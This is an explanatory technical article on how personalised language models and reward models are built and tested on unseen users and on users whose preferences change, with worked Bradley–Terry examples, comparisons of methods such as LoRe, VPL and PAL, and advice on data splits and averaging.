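# Testing personalised language models on new users and on changed preferences

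## What personalised language models are and what the two tests ask

A language model produces text in reply to a prompt. A personalised language model also uses information about the user, so two people who type the same question can get different answers. Search engines, advertisers and online shops have adapted to individuals for decades, but they mostly rank things that already exist. A language model composes its answer, so it can vary the length, tone, technical level and examples to suit the reader. *A Survey on Personalized Alignment* (Guan, Wu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of two people asking about gene editing. One wants efficacy figures and a frank account of the uncertainties, while the other is better served by a comparison with an eraser that fixes mistakes in a recipe.

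Anyone who puts such a model into use needs to know whether it works for people who contributed nothing to its training, and whether it keeps serving a person whose preferences have changed. Most users of a popular model belong to the first group. ChatGPT, OpenAI's chatbot, had over 1.2 billion weekly users by December 2026, up from about 900 million in February, according to the Chinese technology outlet IT之家's *OpenAI 称 ChatGPT AI 周活用户超 12 亿，付费用户超过 1 亿* (2026). A model trained around February could have had few or no records of the people who arrived later. Research data sets cover far fewer people. *One Adapts to Any* (2026), a paper on scoring models for individual users, uses 1,287 people from one data set and 40 from another.

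ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and Anthropic's Claude also keep information about a person between sessions, as *Evaluating the Hidden Costs of Personalization in Large Language Models* (2026) notes. OpenAI describes "multi-year time horizons" in *Dreaming*, its 2026 announcement of a new memory system, and concedes that its older saved memories tended to go stale. Staying current is now one of the three aims by which it evaluates memory. Its example is a trip to Singapore, which a system can tell is over from the date, but a change of taste usually has no date.

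Ordinary benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions with a scoring rule, miss this because the model being tested has no information about any user. In *The Inadequacy of Offline LLM Evaluations*, Wang, Ho and Koyejo (2025) had 800 ChatGPT and Gemini users paste the same prompts into their own accounts, and compared the replies with those from blank sessions. On a question about which companies to recommend, Tesla appeared in 93% of the blank-session replies and 35% of the replies from users' own accounts. The study shows that answers vary more in real use, but it did not measure whether users preferred the replies from their own accounts.

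### Ways of putting the user into the model

Developers can put information about a user either in the prompt or in the model's parameters, the learned numbers that determine what it writes. *PLUME* (2026), which proposes a compact method for putting it in the parameters, divides the field in much the same way.

Prompt methods differ in where the text comes from. With a profile, the application places a description such as "nurse, vegetarian, prefers short answers" above every question. With retrieved history, the application searches the user's past conversations and pastes in those closest to the current question. With memory, the system writes notes during or after one conversation and carries them into the next. None of these methods changes the model's parameters, so they take little compute, and a person can read and correct the text. But a prompt has a limited length, as Xie, Wu and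 colleagues (2025) point out in *A Survey on Personalized and Pluralistic Preference Alignment in Large Language Models*. Retrieved history helps only if the search finds the right records.

Parameter methods represent the user as numbers. *Personalized Language Modeling from Personalized Human Feedback* (2024) trains a user vector, a short list of numbers for each person, and places it in front of the prompt, where it works like a few extra words. If the user is unknown, the method uses a generic vector trained on the same users' choices with their identities removed. An adapter is a small set of additional weights for one person, attached to a model that everybody shares. A personal reward model scores a response by how much a particular person is expected to like it, and developers use the scores either to train the language model or to pick the best of several drafts. *Reflections and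 New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) lists three drawbacks of training for each person. It needs a good deal of data from people who usually supply little, it may fit their accidental habits, and it takes more computation than prompting.

The boundary is blurred because a reward model can also take the user's history as text. *Using Context Is Not Enough* (2026) sorts personal reward models by whether they do that, compress the history into a vector, or adjust parameters for each user. Some systems personalise for a group of similar people, which *Personalization of Large Language Models* (Zhang, Rossi and colleagues, 2024) calls a persona and distinguishes from a single user. This is coarser but suits users with little data.

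### Preference pairs and the Bradley–Terry formula

Much of the training and testing uses preference pairs, each consisting of two responses to one prompt and a record of which one the user preferred. In an example from Guan and colleagues, a user planning a trip to Japan prefers a response with practical tips to one that surveys the country's regions and history. The same user prefers speaking techniques to an account of Greek rhetoric. One can infer from a few such pairs that the user likes practical advice, a preference that ought to carry over to a question about blockchain.

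To turn choices into scores, researchers commonly use a formula that Bradley and Terry published in 1952. Bose, Xiong and colleagues (2025), in *LoRe*, start from the version with one reward r for everybody:

P(a preferred to b) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(a) − r(b))))

Here a and b are two responses to the same prompt. Equal scores give a probability of 0.5, a lead of one point gives 0.73, and a lead of two gives 0.88. Training adjusts r to make the choices people made as probable as possible. Only the difference between the scores matters, so adding ten points to both responses doesn't change the prediction. A score of 7 for one person and 5 for another is therefore no evidence about which of them is happier, so tests of reward models usually count how often the model ranks a person's own pairs correctly.

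The personal version lets the reward depend on the user u as well:

P(u prefers a to b) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(a, u) − r(b, u))))

Ines and Tom are two invented users. Ines likes short answers and Tom likes long ones. For some question, Ines's reward is 3 for the short answer and 1 for the long one, so she picks the short answer with probability 1/(1 + exp(−2)), or 0.88. Tom's rewards are reversed, so he picks the short answer with probability 0.12. If equal numbers of their choices are pooled without names, the short answer is chosen half the time. The best-fitting shared reward then gives both answers the same score, and the model predicts 0.5 for each user. *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization* (2026) describes the same result for two users who disagree about formal and casual replies. A model of this kind, trained on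 everyone's pooled preferences without information about who the user is, is the non-personalised baseline. In this example it is right half the time, while a correct personal model is right 88% of the time. The personal model cannot do better because the remaining 12% comes from the users' own inconsistency.

The benefit of personalisation depends on how much people disagree. In *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features*, Barreto, Dumoulin and colleagues (2025) illustrate this with a game in which a player chooses a response either before or after learning who the user is. Choosing afterwards can never do worse on average. With Ines and Tom, it raises the expected success from 0.5 to 0.88, but if Tom shared Ines's taste, both figures would be 0.88 and knowing who the user is would not help. Barreto and colleagues show that in such a case a personal model may need more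 data than a shared one to reach the same accuracy.

### Three things a test can hold out

Holding data out means keeping it out of training and using it only for scoring. With personal data, a researcher can run three different tests by holding out new prompts from a known user, all the data from some users, or data from a later period.

Suppose Ines supplied 40 preference pairs between January and March, and the developer trained on 30 of them. The other 10 form a new-prompt test. The questions are new, but Ines is a seen user, meaning someone who contributed training data, and the 10 pairs come from the same months as the 30. A model that has learned that she prefers short answers will get about 88% of them right.

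For a new-user test, the developer removes all 40 of Ines's pairs before training, so she is an unseen user. The developer then gives the model perhaps five of her pairs as an adaptation set, the few examples it may use before the test, and scores it on the other 35. *PerSPL* (2026) uses this setup and keeps the adaptation pairs separate from the scoring pairs. A user split is a division of the data in which no person appears in both training and test. The model has to infer a new person's preferences from five choices and what it has learned from other people.

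In June, Ines starts an evening course in statistics and begins to want full worked explanations. A later-time test uses a time split, in which the pairs up to March are used for training or as history and the pairs from June onwards for scoring. All the older evidence now points to an outdated preference, one she has since replaced.

A model can score well on new prompts from people in its training data and still fail on new users or after preferences change. Suppose a crude model stores one entry, "short" or "long", for each person in the training data and applies the majority taste to anyone else. Suppose also that the majority likes long answers. On new prompts from Ines, the model looks up "short" and scores 88%. If Ines is instead an unseen user and the model cannot use her five pairs, it applies the majority taste and scores 12%. After June, if her taste has fully reversed, the model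 still looks up "short" and again scores 12%. A good result on new users doesn't guarantee a good result at later times either. A method that infers a new user's taste perfectly from five pairs will infer the wrong taste if all five date from March and the taste has since changed.

There is a mathematical reason, too, why more data from known people cannot stand in for more people. Barreto and colleagues call success on new prompts from the original raters intra-user generalisation, and success across the whole population inter-user generalisation. They then prove a bound on the gap between a model's average error in training and its average error over the population. With m raters who each judge n pairs, the main term of the bound grows with the square root of

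(W/n + B) / m

where W is how much the error varies from one pair to another for the same person, and B is how much the average error varies between people. More pairs per rater shrink W/n towards zero but leave B/m untouched. Only more raters reduce it. A thousand further choices from Ines would say a great deal about Ines and almost nothing about Tom.

One experiment can still measure both kinds of success if it keeps their scores separate. *One Adapts to Any* splits its users into seen and unseen groups of equal size. Where people have supplied enough pairs, it also splits each person's data into training and test sets, and it uses the unseen users' training sets only for adaptation. This design covers new prompts and new users but includes no data from a later time.

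### Following a change without inventing one

A preference shift is a real change in what a user prefers, as opposed to noise in how they answer. A model is robust to preference shift if it adapts to real changes and does not react when there has been none.

*HorizonBench* (Li, Paranjape and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of changing preferences, describes a user by a list of preferences, each with a current value. These values stay constant until a life event alters a few of them. Each test question concerns either a preference that has changed since the user first expressed it (a changed item) or one that has not (an unchanged item). In the paper's example, a woman who has said she enjoys Socratic discussion becomes a chief executive and from then on wants direct frameworks, but never says so. An assistant that answers her in the Socratic style has correctly retrieved her earlier statement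 but got her current preference wrong.

Either demand is easy to meet alone. A model that never updates will never wrongly revise an unchanged preference, and one that adopts whatever the user did last will catch any change that shows in the user's choices. But people are inconsistent even when their preferences haven't changed. Ines, with her two-point preference for short answers, picks the long one 12% of the time. If her choices are independent of one another, a system that reverses her profile after a single contrary choice has a 92% chance of wrongly reversing it at least once in 20 comparisons. Waiting for three contrary choices in a row brings that chance below 3%. After a real reversal, however, the system then needs about four comparisons on average to react, instead of about one, and Ines gets the wrong kind of answer in the meantime. *RGMem* (2025), a memory system for language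 models, also waits, revising a profile only once enough evidence has accumulated.

Other things besides noise can be mistaken for a change in preference. A user may want something just for today, so *CarryOn* (2026), a system for household-style robot assistance, keeps temporary instructions in the current conversation and writes only lasting preferences to memory. The same person may also want different styles in different settings, as Xie and colleagues observe. Or the user may be asking on behalf of someone else. *Your Chatbot Has a Long Memory. That Isn’t Always a Good Thing*, a Wall Street Journal article reprinted in the Hindustan Times, mentions a parent who asks about a child's possible attention disorder and weeks later gets productivity advice shaped around it.

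The same article describes a case that is harder to classify. A man in Utah told his chatbot about his separation so that it would leave his wife out of a travel plan. The plan had to reflect this real change, but the chatbot also brought up the divorce, unwanted, when he asked about his schedule and when he complained about work. A model can apply a change correctly where it matters and still apply it where it doesn't, so the unchanged items in a test should include some that are closely related to the change.

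*AlpsBench* (2026), a benchmark built on real dialogues, has an assistant classify each memory update as retention, addition or modification, so the right answer can be to leave an entry unchanged. That may be the right answer most of the time in ordinary use. *PersonaMem-v3* (2026) traced preferences through a million records of real user activity and found that people returned to the same interests in 77% of the trajectories, while an interest faded in 13%. Changed and unchanged items need separate scores, because a model that never updates would score 80% on a test with 80 unchanged items and 20 changed ones.

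## How models represent a new user and a user who has changed

Whether a model can handle a new user, or one whose preferences have changed, depends on what it stores about each person and how it combines successive pieces of evidence. Researchers designed most published methods with new users in mind, and readers can find how a method treats them directly in its paper. Readers usually have to work out from the formulas how a method treats a user whose preferences have changed, and most of those formulas contain no dates.

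### A vector for each known user

P-DPO is the method behind the user vectors in *Personalized Language Modeling from Personalized Human Feedback*. The name is short for personalised direct preference optimisation, in which the language model trains on preference pairs directly, without a separate reward model. In one version the vector for user i is

e_i = e_0 + o_i

where e_0 is common to everybody and o_i is an offset for that one person. Another version builds each vector as a weighted mixture of a few shared ones, which takes less storage when there are many users. Training uses each preference pair both with and without the user's ID, and minimises

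α × (error with the ID) + (1 − α) × (error without it)

where α, a number between 0 and 1, sets the balance. The second term trains e_0 to serve as the generic vector for strangers.

In one experiment, the researchers took ten people who had compared summaries of Reddit posts and replaced their choices with artificial ones, so that seven always preferred the longer summary and three the shorter. For each of the three, the trained model extrapolated the preference for shorter summaries and wrote nothing, although the training data contained no empty summaries. With the generic vector, it wrote summaries about as long as those of the non-personalised baseline, which had learned the majority's preference for longer ones. A new user who likes short summaries would therefore get long ones. The model can also use a written profile if the new user supplies one, but the published method has no way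 to turn a few of that user's choices into a vector. *When Personalization Meets Reality* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2025) therefore marks the reward-model version as unable to adapt to new users.

A known user's vector stays fixed until the next training run. *PRISM-X* (Kirk, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested such vectors on 530 participants who returned two years after giving their preferences and talked to a model that still used the vectors learned from their old data. The loss function implies that retraining on fresh choices would help only partly, though this is not an experimental result. The loss sums a user's errors over all stored pairs regardless of date, so if Ines has 40 old pairs and five new ones, the best-fitting vector mostly reproduces her old taste.

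### Shared reward functions with personal weights

LoRe, the method of Bose and colleagues, stores a short list of weights for each person. A set of B reward functions, the same for everyone, scores each response, and the personal reward is their weighted sum:

r(a, u) = w_1 R_1(a) + w_2 R_2(a) + … + w_B R_B(a)

The weights belong to user u. None is negative, and they add up to one. Training on the seen users finds the functions and everybody's weights together. It averages each person's errors first, so that people with many pairs do not dominate. For a new user the functions stay fixed, and the developer fits only the weights, choosing those that minimise the sum, over the user's pairs, of

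log(1 + exp(−(r(chosen, u) − r(rejected, u))))

This is the Bradley–Terry fit again, with very few unknowns.

Suppose there are two shared functions, one for brevity and one for detail. The brevity function scores a short answer 3 and a long one 1, and the detail function does the reverse. If w is the weight on brevity, the short answer scores 4w − 2 points higher than the long one. Ines, with her two-point lead for the short answer, has w = 1, and Tom has w = 0. A new user who picks the short answer in four comparisons out of five gets a w of about 0.85, which gives an 80% chance of picking the short answer next time. Five comparisons can be enough for a rough estimate because w is the only number to estimate.

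The formula also limits how well the model can represent a new user, because the weights can only mix what the shared functions already measure. If those functions measure brevity and detail but not humour, a newcomer who cares about humour will be represented as some blend of brevity and detail.

PAL (Chen, Rege and colleagues, 2024), proposed a year before LoRe, represents users in a similar way but uses geometry. It borrows the idea of an ideal point from psychology. Responses and users are points in the same feature space, and a user tends to prefer whichever response is closer to their own point, called the ideal point. This point is a weighted average of a few prototype points that all users share. For a new user, PAL keeps the prototypes and the mapping into the feature space fixed and learns only the weights. If the new user has supplied no examples, the model can start from the average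 of the users it has already seen. In a second version, the prototypes depend on the prompt, so the same person can want different things from a recipe and a contract. Bose and colleagues point out that this version is a special case of their own formula.

Shenfeld, Faltings and colleagues (2025), in *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization*, also use weighted sums, but their method chooses which questions to ask. After each answer, it asks about the pair of responses on which its prediction could be most wrong, given the answers so far. They report that 10 to 20 questions are enough. A penalty on large weights keeps the estimate stable when there are few answers. Before the first answer, the penalty sets every weight to zero, so the model gives both responses in every pair an equal chance of being preferred, which is a less useful default than PAL's average user.

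None of these fits uses the date of a comparison. Suppose a system holds 20 old comparisons from Ines. She chose the short answer in 18 of them, but since June she has always chosen the long one. With the two functions above, and refitting after every comparison, LoRe predicts whichever length she has chosen more often. After 16 new comparisons, she has chosen each length 18 times and the weights are equal. The seventeenth changes the prediction to "long". If the system had held 200 old comparisons in the same proportions, it would have needed 161 new ones, so it adapts more slowly to a change in someone who has used it longer.

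The method of Shenfeld and colleagues has a further difficulty with a user whose preferences have changed. It computes its uncertainty from a matrix that every answer adds to, however old the answer is. After years of use, little uncertainty would remain to prompt a question, just when a question would be most useful. Both this difficulty and the vote count are deductions from the formulas.

### Encoders that infer the user from examples

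Fitting weights means solving a small optimisation problem for each person. An encoder avoids this by using a network that takes in a set of a user's preference pairs and outputs a description of the user. The model then needs only a handful of pairs from a new user, with no extra training. *Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning* (Poddar, Wan and colleagues, 2024) proposed one such method, VPL.

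A language model turns each prompt and response into a list of numbers. A small network combines the two responses in each pair with a record of which one the user chose. An attention layer, which lets the pairs influence one another, merges the results into a mean and a variance for the user vector. The reward network draws a vector from that distribution and uses it to score new responses. Training optimises the whole system to predict the user's other choices and penalises it for moving the distribution far from a default that is the same for everyone.

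Because the output is a distribution, the model can choose questions whose answers would narrow it. In simulated robot tasks, Poddar and colleagues found that choosing questions this way achieved the same performance with half as many questions. For language models, they imagine a new user answering two to eight items from a fixed questionnaire.

They also tested VPL on unreliable evidence by flipping some of the answers given to the encoder. VPL still did better than the earlier methods with a quarter of the answers flipped, but no better than the non-personalised baseline with half flipped. They present this as a test of noise, but it also suggests how VPL would handle a user whose preferences have changed. One of their data sets has two kinds of simulated user, who disagree on every pair, so flipping one user's answer turns it into the other's. A set with half its answers flipped therefore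 looks like the record of a user who switched tastes halfway through. VPL would probably treat that person as an average user, without giving more weight to the later answers, which all reflect the new taste.

*Swap-guided Preference Learning for Personalized Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) makes the model fall back on the average by design. Its reward network gives the user vector more influence when the signal about the user is strong and less when it is uncertain. This is sensible for a new user who has made two ambiguous choices. The network might treat a user whose old and new choices conflict the same way, so that she loses personalisation for a while instead of getting the wrong kind.

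VRF, the method of *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization*, joins an encoder to LoRe's weighted sum. For each pair i, a network puts out an estimate m_i of where the user lies in a preference space and a variance v_i for that estimate. The method then pools the estimates, giving more influence to the more precise ones:

pooled mean = (m_1/v_1 + … + m_n/v_n) / (1/v_1 + … + 1/v_n)

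pooled variance = 1 / (1/v_1 + … + 1/v_n)

Each user and each shared reward function has a distribution in the same space, and the user's weight on a function depends on how close the two distributions are. The network computes a new user's weights in one pass. A known user's weights were saved during training, so by default a known user's profile is older than a new user's.

Every example adds a positive number to the sum in the second formula. The pooled variance therefore falls with each example, and the paper presents this as a merit, since more observations ought to give a firmer estimate. But the age of an example doesn't enter, and neither does its agreement with the others. Take Ines again. Put a preference for short answers at +1 and for long ones at −1, and give each comparison a variance of 1. (These are invented numbers; a trained encoder would assign its own.)

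After the 20 old comparisons, the pooled mean is 0.8 and the variance is 1/20, or 0.05. Adding 16 new ones moves the mean to 0 and reduces the variance to 1/36, or about 0.028. The estimate is now less uncertain than it was before her taste changed, even though it describes a middling taste that she has never had.

VRF has a second measure of uncertainty, which would respond to a profile half way between "short" and "long". When a user's weights are spread over several reward functions that disagree about a pair of responses, the training loss moves the predicted probability closer to one half. This makes the prediction more cautious but doesn't change which response ranks higher, so the model wouldn't switch to long answers any sooner.

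### Training a model to adapt

Meta-learning means training a model on many small learning problems so that it becomes good at learning the next one. In personalisation, each user is one such problem. Meta-learning suits new users particularly well because each training problem resembles the situation the model will face with them, where it gets a few examples and is then tested.

MRM, the method of *One Adapts to Any*, has LoRe's weighted sum at its core and learns a good place to start fitting the weights. Each person's training pairs fall into a small support set, 10% of the total, and a query set with the rest. In the inner loop, the weights begin at the shared starting values w_0 and take one step in the direction that reduces the error on the support set:

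w_u = w_0 − (step size) × (slope of the error on u's support set)

The outer loop tests the adjusted weights on the query set and uses the error to correct w_0 and the shared reward functions, so that the same single step would have worked better. After many rounds, one step from w_0 greatly improves the fit for most people. For a new user, the model starts from w_0 and takes one or a few steps on the adaptation set.

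The outer loop also gives more weight to people whose query error stays high after the step, whom the paper describes as having unique or inconsistent feedback. Someone who changed her mind during data collection could well be among them. MRM would then give her more weight but have no way to record why her error stayed high.

*Group Preference Optimization* (GPO; Zhao, Dang and Grover, 2023) does not use an inner step. It adds a separate small network to the language model. Each round of training picks a group or a person, randomly splits their answers into context and targets, and trains the network to predict the targets from the context. The size of the context varies so that the network learns to predict from few or many answers. After training, a new person's answers are added as context, and no parameters change. In the test on individuals, the network used 12 of a participant's 30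 survey answers as context and predicted the other 18.

Zhao and colleagues also removed the network's markers for each item's position in the sequence, so shuffling the context cannot change the prediction. This suits a survey filled in at one sitting, where the order of the questions carries no information about the person's opinions. For Ines, however, 18 short choices followed by 17 long ones produce exactly the same prediction as the same 35 in reverse order. GPO can still give some examples more influence than others, such as those that resemble the current question, but it cannot favour recent ones unless the examples include their dates.

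Adding dates to the answers wouldn't be enough by itself. Randomly splitting one person's answers into context and targets trains the network as if both reflect the same preferences, so the training doesn't reward giving recent answers more weight. A developer could instead take the context from earlier months and the targets from later ones, which would require dated records that include people whose preferences changed in between. The outer loop would then reward whatever use of the dates best predicts later choices. MRM could use the same split. This suggestion is based on how the training works.

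### History and memory in the prompt

Kirk and colleagues note that systems in use mostly personalise by adding information about the user to the system prompt, the instructions a model reads before the conversation.

Kirk and colleagues compared two kinds of text to represent a user. One described the participant by age, gender, employment and similar details. The other was a short profile that GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, wrote from those details and the person's stated preferences, conversations and ratings. *SynthesizeMe! Inducing Persona-Guided Prompts for Personalized Reward Models in LLMs* (2025) also uses a language model to infer a persona from a user's earlier choices. The version that Dong and colleagues tested instead retrieves the three past preference pairs whose prompts are most similar to the current prompt.

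A new user has no history, so these systems begin with an empty profile and behave like the model without personalisation. A few demographic details can stand in for the missing history, but the systems then treat two users with the same details the same way. However, they can use a new user's first recorded choice straight away.

When old and new evidence conflict, the outcome depends on what reaches the prompt. Retrieval by similarity ignores dates. If Ines has 40 old pairs and five new ones, and similarity is unrelated to date, all three retrieved pairs will be old 70% of the time, and at least two will be old 97% of the time. The prompt in June would then contain evidence from March, with nothing to mark it as old. A written profile depends instead on a single act of summarising. The summary may state that she likes short answers, that she likes both kinds, or that she has wanted full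 explanations since she began her course.

None of the numerical designs can store that last sentence as it stands. Text can record the order of events and a reason, and a single note can override any number of earlier choices. But no formula makes the language model act on what the text says. One can calculate what LoRe will do after 17 comparisons, but finding out whether a model with both an old note and a new one in its prompt follows the new one requires a test.

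### Discounting old choices

The obvious fix for the numerical designs is to give older evidence less weight. Suppose that each time Ines makes a comparison, the system multiplies the weight of every earlier one by 0.8. The newest comparison has a weight of 1, the one before it 0.8, the one before that 0.64, and so on. Once the history is long, the system can get the same result without storing it by keeping one running estimate and moving it a fifth of the way towards each new choice.

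Her 20 old comparisons now have a total weight of about 4.9, compared with 20 under equal weighting. After three long choices in a row, the old comparisons weigh 2.5 and the new ones 2.4. After a fourth, the old ones weigh about 2.0 and the new ones about 3.0, so the prediction flips by the fourth new comparison. It flips after two or three if her two old long choices were recent.

Discounting older comparisons makes the estimate less precise for users whose preferences haven't changed. For a weighted average, the number of equally weighted comparisons that would give the same precision is the square of the sum of the weights, divided by the sum of their squares. With a discount of 0.8 and a long history, this is (1 + 0.8)/(1 − 0.8), or 9. The estimate for a stable user therefore never becomes more precise than one from nine equally weighted comparisons, however long the history. For someone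 who picks short answers 90% of the time, the typical error in the estimated share levels off at 10 percentage points. With equal weighting, the error is 6.7 points after 20 comparisons and 3 points after 100.

The same calculation for other discounts gives the figures below. The second column assumes that Ines's two old long choices were her earliest, which is the slowest case. The last column is for the stable user with a 90% preference.

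| Discount per comparison | New choices before the prediction flips | Effective memory (comparisons) | Typical error for a stable user (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (equal weighting) | 17 | All of them | 6.7 after 20, 3.0 after 100 |
| 0.95 | 9 | 39 | 4.8 |
| 0.9 | 6 | 19 | 6.9 |
| 0.8 | 4 | 9 | 10.0 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 3 | 17.3 |

With a discount factor of 0.5, the newest comparison outweighs all the earlier ones together, so the system predicts whatever the user did last. Even a factor of 0.8 can misjudge users with mild preferences. If a user consistently picks the short answer 70% of the time, the discounted estimate falls on the wrong side of one half about 10% of the time. With 20 equally weighted comparisons this happens less than 2% of the time, and with 100 it practically never happens. A steeper discount updates the estimate faster but makes it less precise, so no single setting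 is best for both stable users and users who have changed.

A discount would fit easily into VRF's pooling. If each older example lost a fifth of its precision with every new one, the pooled variance would level off at about a fifth of a single example's variance instead of falling towards zero. The model would always allow for the possibility that the user's preferences had changed. But this discount has no effect while the user is away, because it applies only when a new example arrives. If Ines stops using the system in March and returns in September, her profile has the same variance as when she left. The discount would have to depend on elapsed time to increase the variance during her absence.

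Discounting older comparisons can also weaken the system's record of preferences that haven't changed. A preference pair may bear on length, tone, technical level or several of these at once. If only one comparison in ten bears on tone, the most recent of them may well be ten steps back, where a discount of 0.8 leaves it with 11% of its original weight. The system would pick up Ines's new taste for long answers quickly, but it would also lose information about the tone she still likes. Discounting separately for each preference avoids this, but it requires identifying which preference a choice was about, and a record that she picked response A over response B doesn't contain that.

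## How to test a model on users it has not seen

To test a model on new users, researchers split the users first, then the prompts or conversations. Chen and colleagues argued in 2024 that alignment must generalise to people outside the training data, and reported accuracy separately for seen and unseen users. Most later work on reward models follows some version of the procedure below, which Bose and colleagues used to test LoRe.

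1. Split the people at random into a seen group and an unseen group.
2. Divide each person's preference pairs into a part for fitting and a part for scoring.
3. Train the shared parts of the model on the seen users' fitting pairs.
4. For each unseen user, take k of the fitting pairs as the adaptation set. The model estimates that person's weights, vector or profile from them, and everything else stays fixed.
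5. Score the model on the person's scoring pairs.
6. Average the scores over the unseen users and, separately, over the seen users.
7. Repeat steps 4 to 6 with other values of k.
8. Repeat the whole procedure with new random splits, and report the mean and the spread.

Steps 1 and 2 produce a training set and a test set from the seen users, and an adaptation set and a test set from the unseen users. Each user's score is the share of their test pairs that the model ranks correctly.

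Testing on seen users as well shows whether a model fails only on new users. When Bose and colleagues tested PAL on one data set, it scored 70.8% for seen users and 59.0% for unseen ones, so it had learned a good deal about its training users that did not transfer to new users.

The spread in step 8 depends on what changes between repetitions. Bose and colleagues drew 20 random splits, as did *One Adapts to Any*. If a developer changes only the model's random starting values, the test users stay the same, so the spread leaves out the variation that comes from which people are tested. New splits capture only part of that variation, because they all draw on the same group of people. If 40 people are divided into two halves, for example, two random splits have on average 10 of their 20 unseen users in common.

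Developers also make choices that the algorithm above leaves out, such as how many shared reward functions to use or when to stop training. If they base these choices on accuracy for the unseen users, the test is no longer fair, because those users' data has influenced the model. Developers can avoid this problem by using a third group of people only for tuning.

### New people and new prompts

Shenfeld and colleagues separate prompts as well as people when they test PReF, their method of weighted reward functions.

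| | Seen users | Unseen users |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts used in training | Training set | Calibration set (used for adaptation) |
| New prompts | Validation set | Test set |

The test set differs from the training set in both its users and its questions. Suppose instead that 30 seen users had all judged the same two summaries of a post, and 27 of them preferred the first. A model could memorise that the first summary wins. It would then probably predict an unseen user's choice between those summaries correctly, without having learned anything about the user or about summaries in general. The measured accuracy would overstate the model's accuracy on new questions, even though no user appeared in both sets.

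Dong and colleagues note that several annotators judged the same items in the summarisation data described below. The same item can therefore appear in both the training and test sets, even when the data is split by annotator.

Too little overlap between the responses that users judge also causes problems. PReF learns its shared functions by comparing different people's judgements of the same responses, but PRISM, a large collection of real users' preferences, lacks the necessary overlap. Shenfeld and colleagues therefore used language models to simulate the participants and produced 50 judgements for each prompt. Their PRISM test has a clean design, but its labels do not come from real users.

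### The three usual data sets

Three data sets recur in this research. In PRISM, 1,500 participants from 75 countries held 8,011 live conversations with 21 language models and gave feedback on the responses. Reddit TL;DR contains Reddit posts with two summaries each, and records the ID of the annotator who chose between them. The third, *PersonalLLM* (Zollo, Siah and colleagues, 2025), is synthetic. It contains 10,402 open-ended prompts, each with responses from eight strong language models, and every response is scored by ten existing reward models. Each simulated user's preferences are a weighted combination of those ten scores.

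Bose and colleagues divided the three as follows.

| Data set | People | Seen / unseen | Training pairs per seen user | Adaptation pairs per unseen user | Material for scoring each person |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PRISM | Real | 643 / 643 | 3.8 on average | 3.9 on average | The other half of their conversations |
| Reddit TL;DR | Real | 20 / 20 | 100 or 150 | 50 | About 2,000 pairs |
| PersonalLLM | Simulated | 1,000 / 1,000 | 45 | 9 | 1,000 prompts |

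PRISM has many real people but little data on each, while TL;DR has a great deal of data on a few real people. Only the simulated data set has both many people and many pairs per person. Bose and colleagues also dropped the people who contributed least to the two real data sets, namely PRISM participants with fewer than six conversations (about one in seven) and TL;DR annotators with fewer than 50 judgements. A new user probably resembles the people they dropped more than those they kept.

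The data sets also differ in how much a personal model could gain. Dong and colleagues define the room for personalisation as the gap between what a non-personalised model can achieve and how consistent each person is. They found that at least one of the five most prolific TL;DR annotators differed from the rest on 49% of the items. Always predicting the majority's choice would still be right 81% to 87% of the time, depending on the annotator. Dong and colleagues think human consistency is unlikely to exceed 0.9, which would leave a gain of between three and nine percentage points.

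They also treated eight of PersonalLLM's reward models as users. At least one of the eight disagreed with the others on 87% of the items, and the majority's choice matched one user's preference only 33% of the time and another's 93% of the time. Simulated users are perfectly consistent, so a personal model could in principle gain 67 points for the first user. A method that gains ten points on PersonalLLM and two on TL;DR may have achieved a larger share of the possible gain on TL;DR.

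### How many examples the new user supplies

Adaptation sets range from zero to hundreds of pairs. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) gives reward models a description of the person but no examples of the person's choices at test time. Bose and colleagues use about four pairs on PRISM and nine on PersonalLLM. Dong and colleagues test with 30, 100 and 300. A user might answer ten questions when setting up an account, but 300 comparisons at a minute each would take five hours, so a result at 300 is more relevant to someone whose choices have accumulated over months.

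If the ranking of methods depends on the size, testing at only one size can also make one method look better than another. Shenfeld and colleagues used simulated users to compare PReF with PAL and with VPL, which uses an encoder.

| Method | After 5 answers | After 10 | After 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| PReF | 77% | 83% | 85% |
| VPL | 78% | 80% | 80% |
| PAL | 56% | 59% | 61% |

A test with five answers would have shown no clear difference between PReF and VPL, because the margins of error were nearly two points either way. A test with 20 would have shown PReF five points ahead. The full curve shows that VPL stopped improving after the first ten answers, while PReF kept improving.

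Adding the non-personalised baseline to the plot also shows how many examples from a new user the personalised model needs before it does better than the ordinary one. The baseline is a flat line because it learns nothing from the new user. Until the personalised model passes that line, a sensible system would give the newcomer the ordinary model. Shenfeld and colleagues found that PReF needed no more than five answers from simulated users to pass it. The curve also shows when further examples stop helping much. Barreto and colleagues found that their model adapted well to 500 held-out synthetic raters from 30 examples each and improved only slightly with more.

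The number of pairs is hard to interpret without knowing how the developer chose them. PReF picks each question for what the answer would reveal, and it performed as well with 15 such questions as with more than 40 random ones. The lower figure suits a product that interviews its new users, while the higher one is closer to a product that learns from whatever they happen to do. The relevance of the examples also matters. Zollo and colleagues ran two experiments with an adaptation set of five earlier prompts from the test user, but the prompts resembled the current one in the first experiment and were random in the second.

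### Averages, the worst-served users and the baseline

Bose and colleagues compute each person's accuracy and then average over people, as does *One Adapts to Any*. *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization* instead computes one accuracy over all test pairs, so people with more pairs count for more. Suppose a model ranks 80% of Ines's 90 test pairs correctly and 40% of Tom's 10. Its accuracy is 76% averaged over pairs but 60% averaged over people.

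Accuracy averaged over test pairs estimates how often the model is right across all its use. Accuracy calculated for each person and then averaged estimates how well the model serves someone picked at random, which is usually more relevant to a question about new users. The average over people is also noisier, because a person with three test pairs counts as much as one with 3,000. The two averages are the same on PersonalLLM, since everyone answers the same 1,000 prompts. On TL;DR, annotators need only 50 judgements to qualify but made about 4,000 on average, so a few prolific annotators could dominate the average over pairs.

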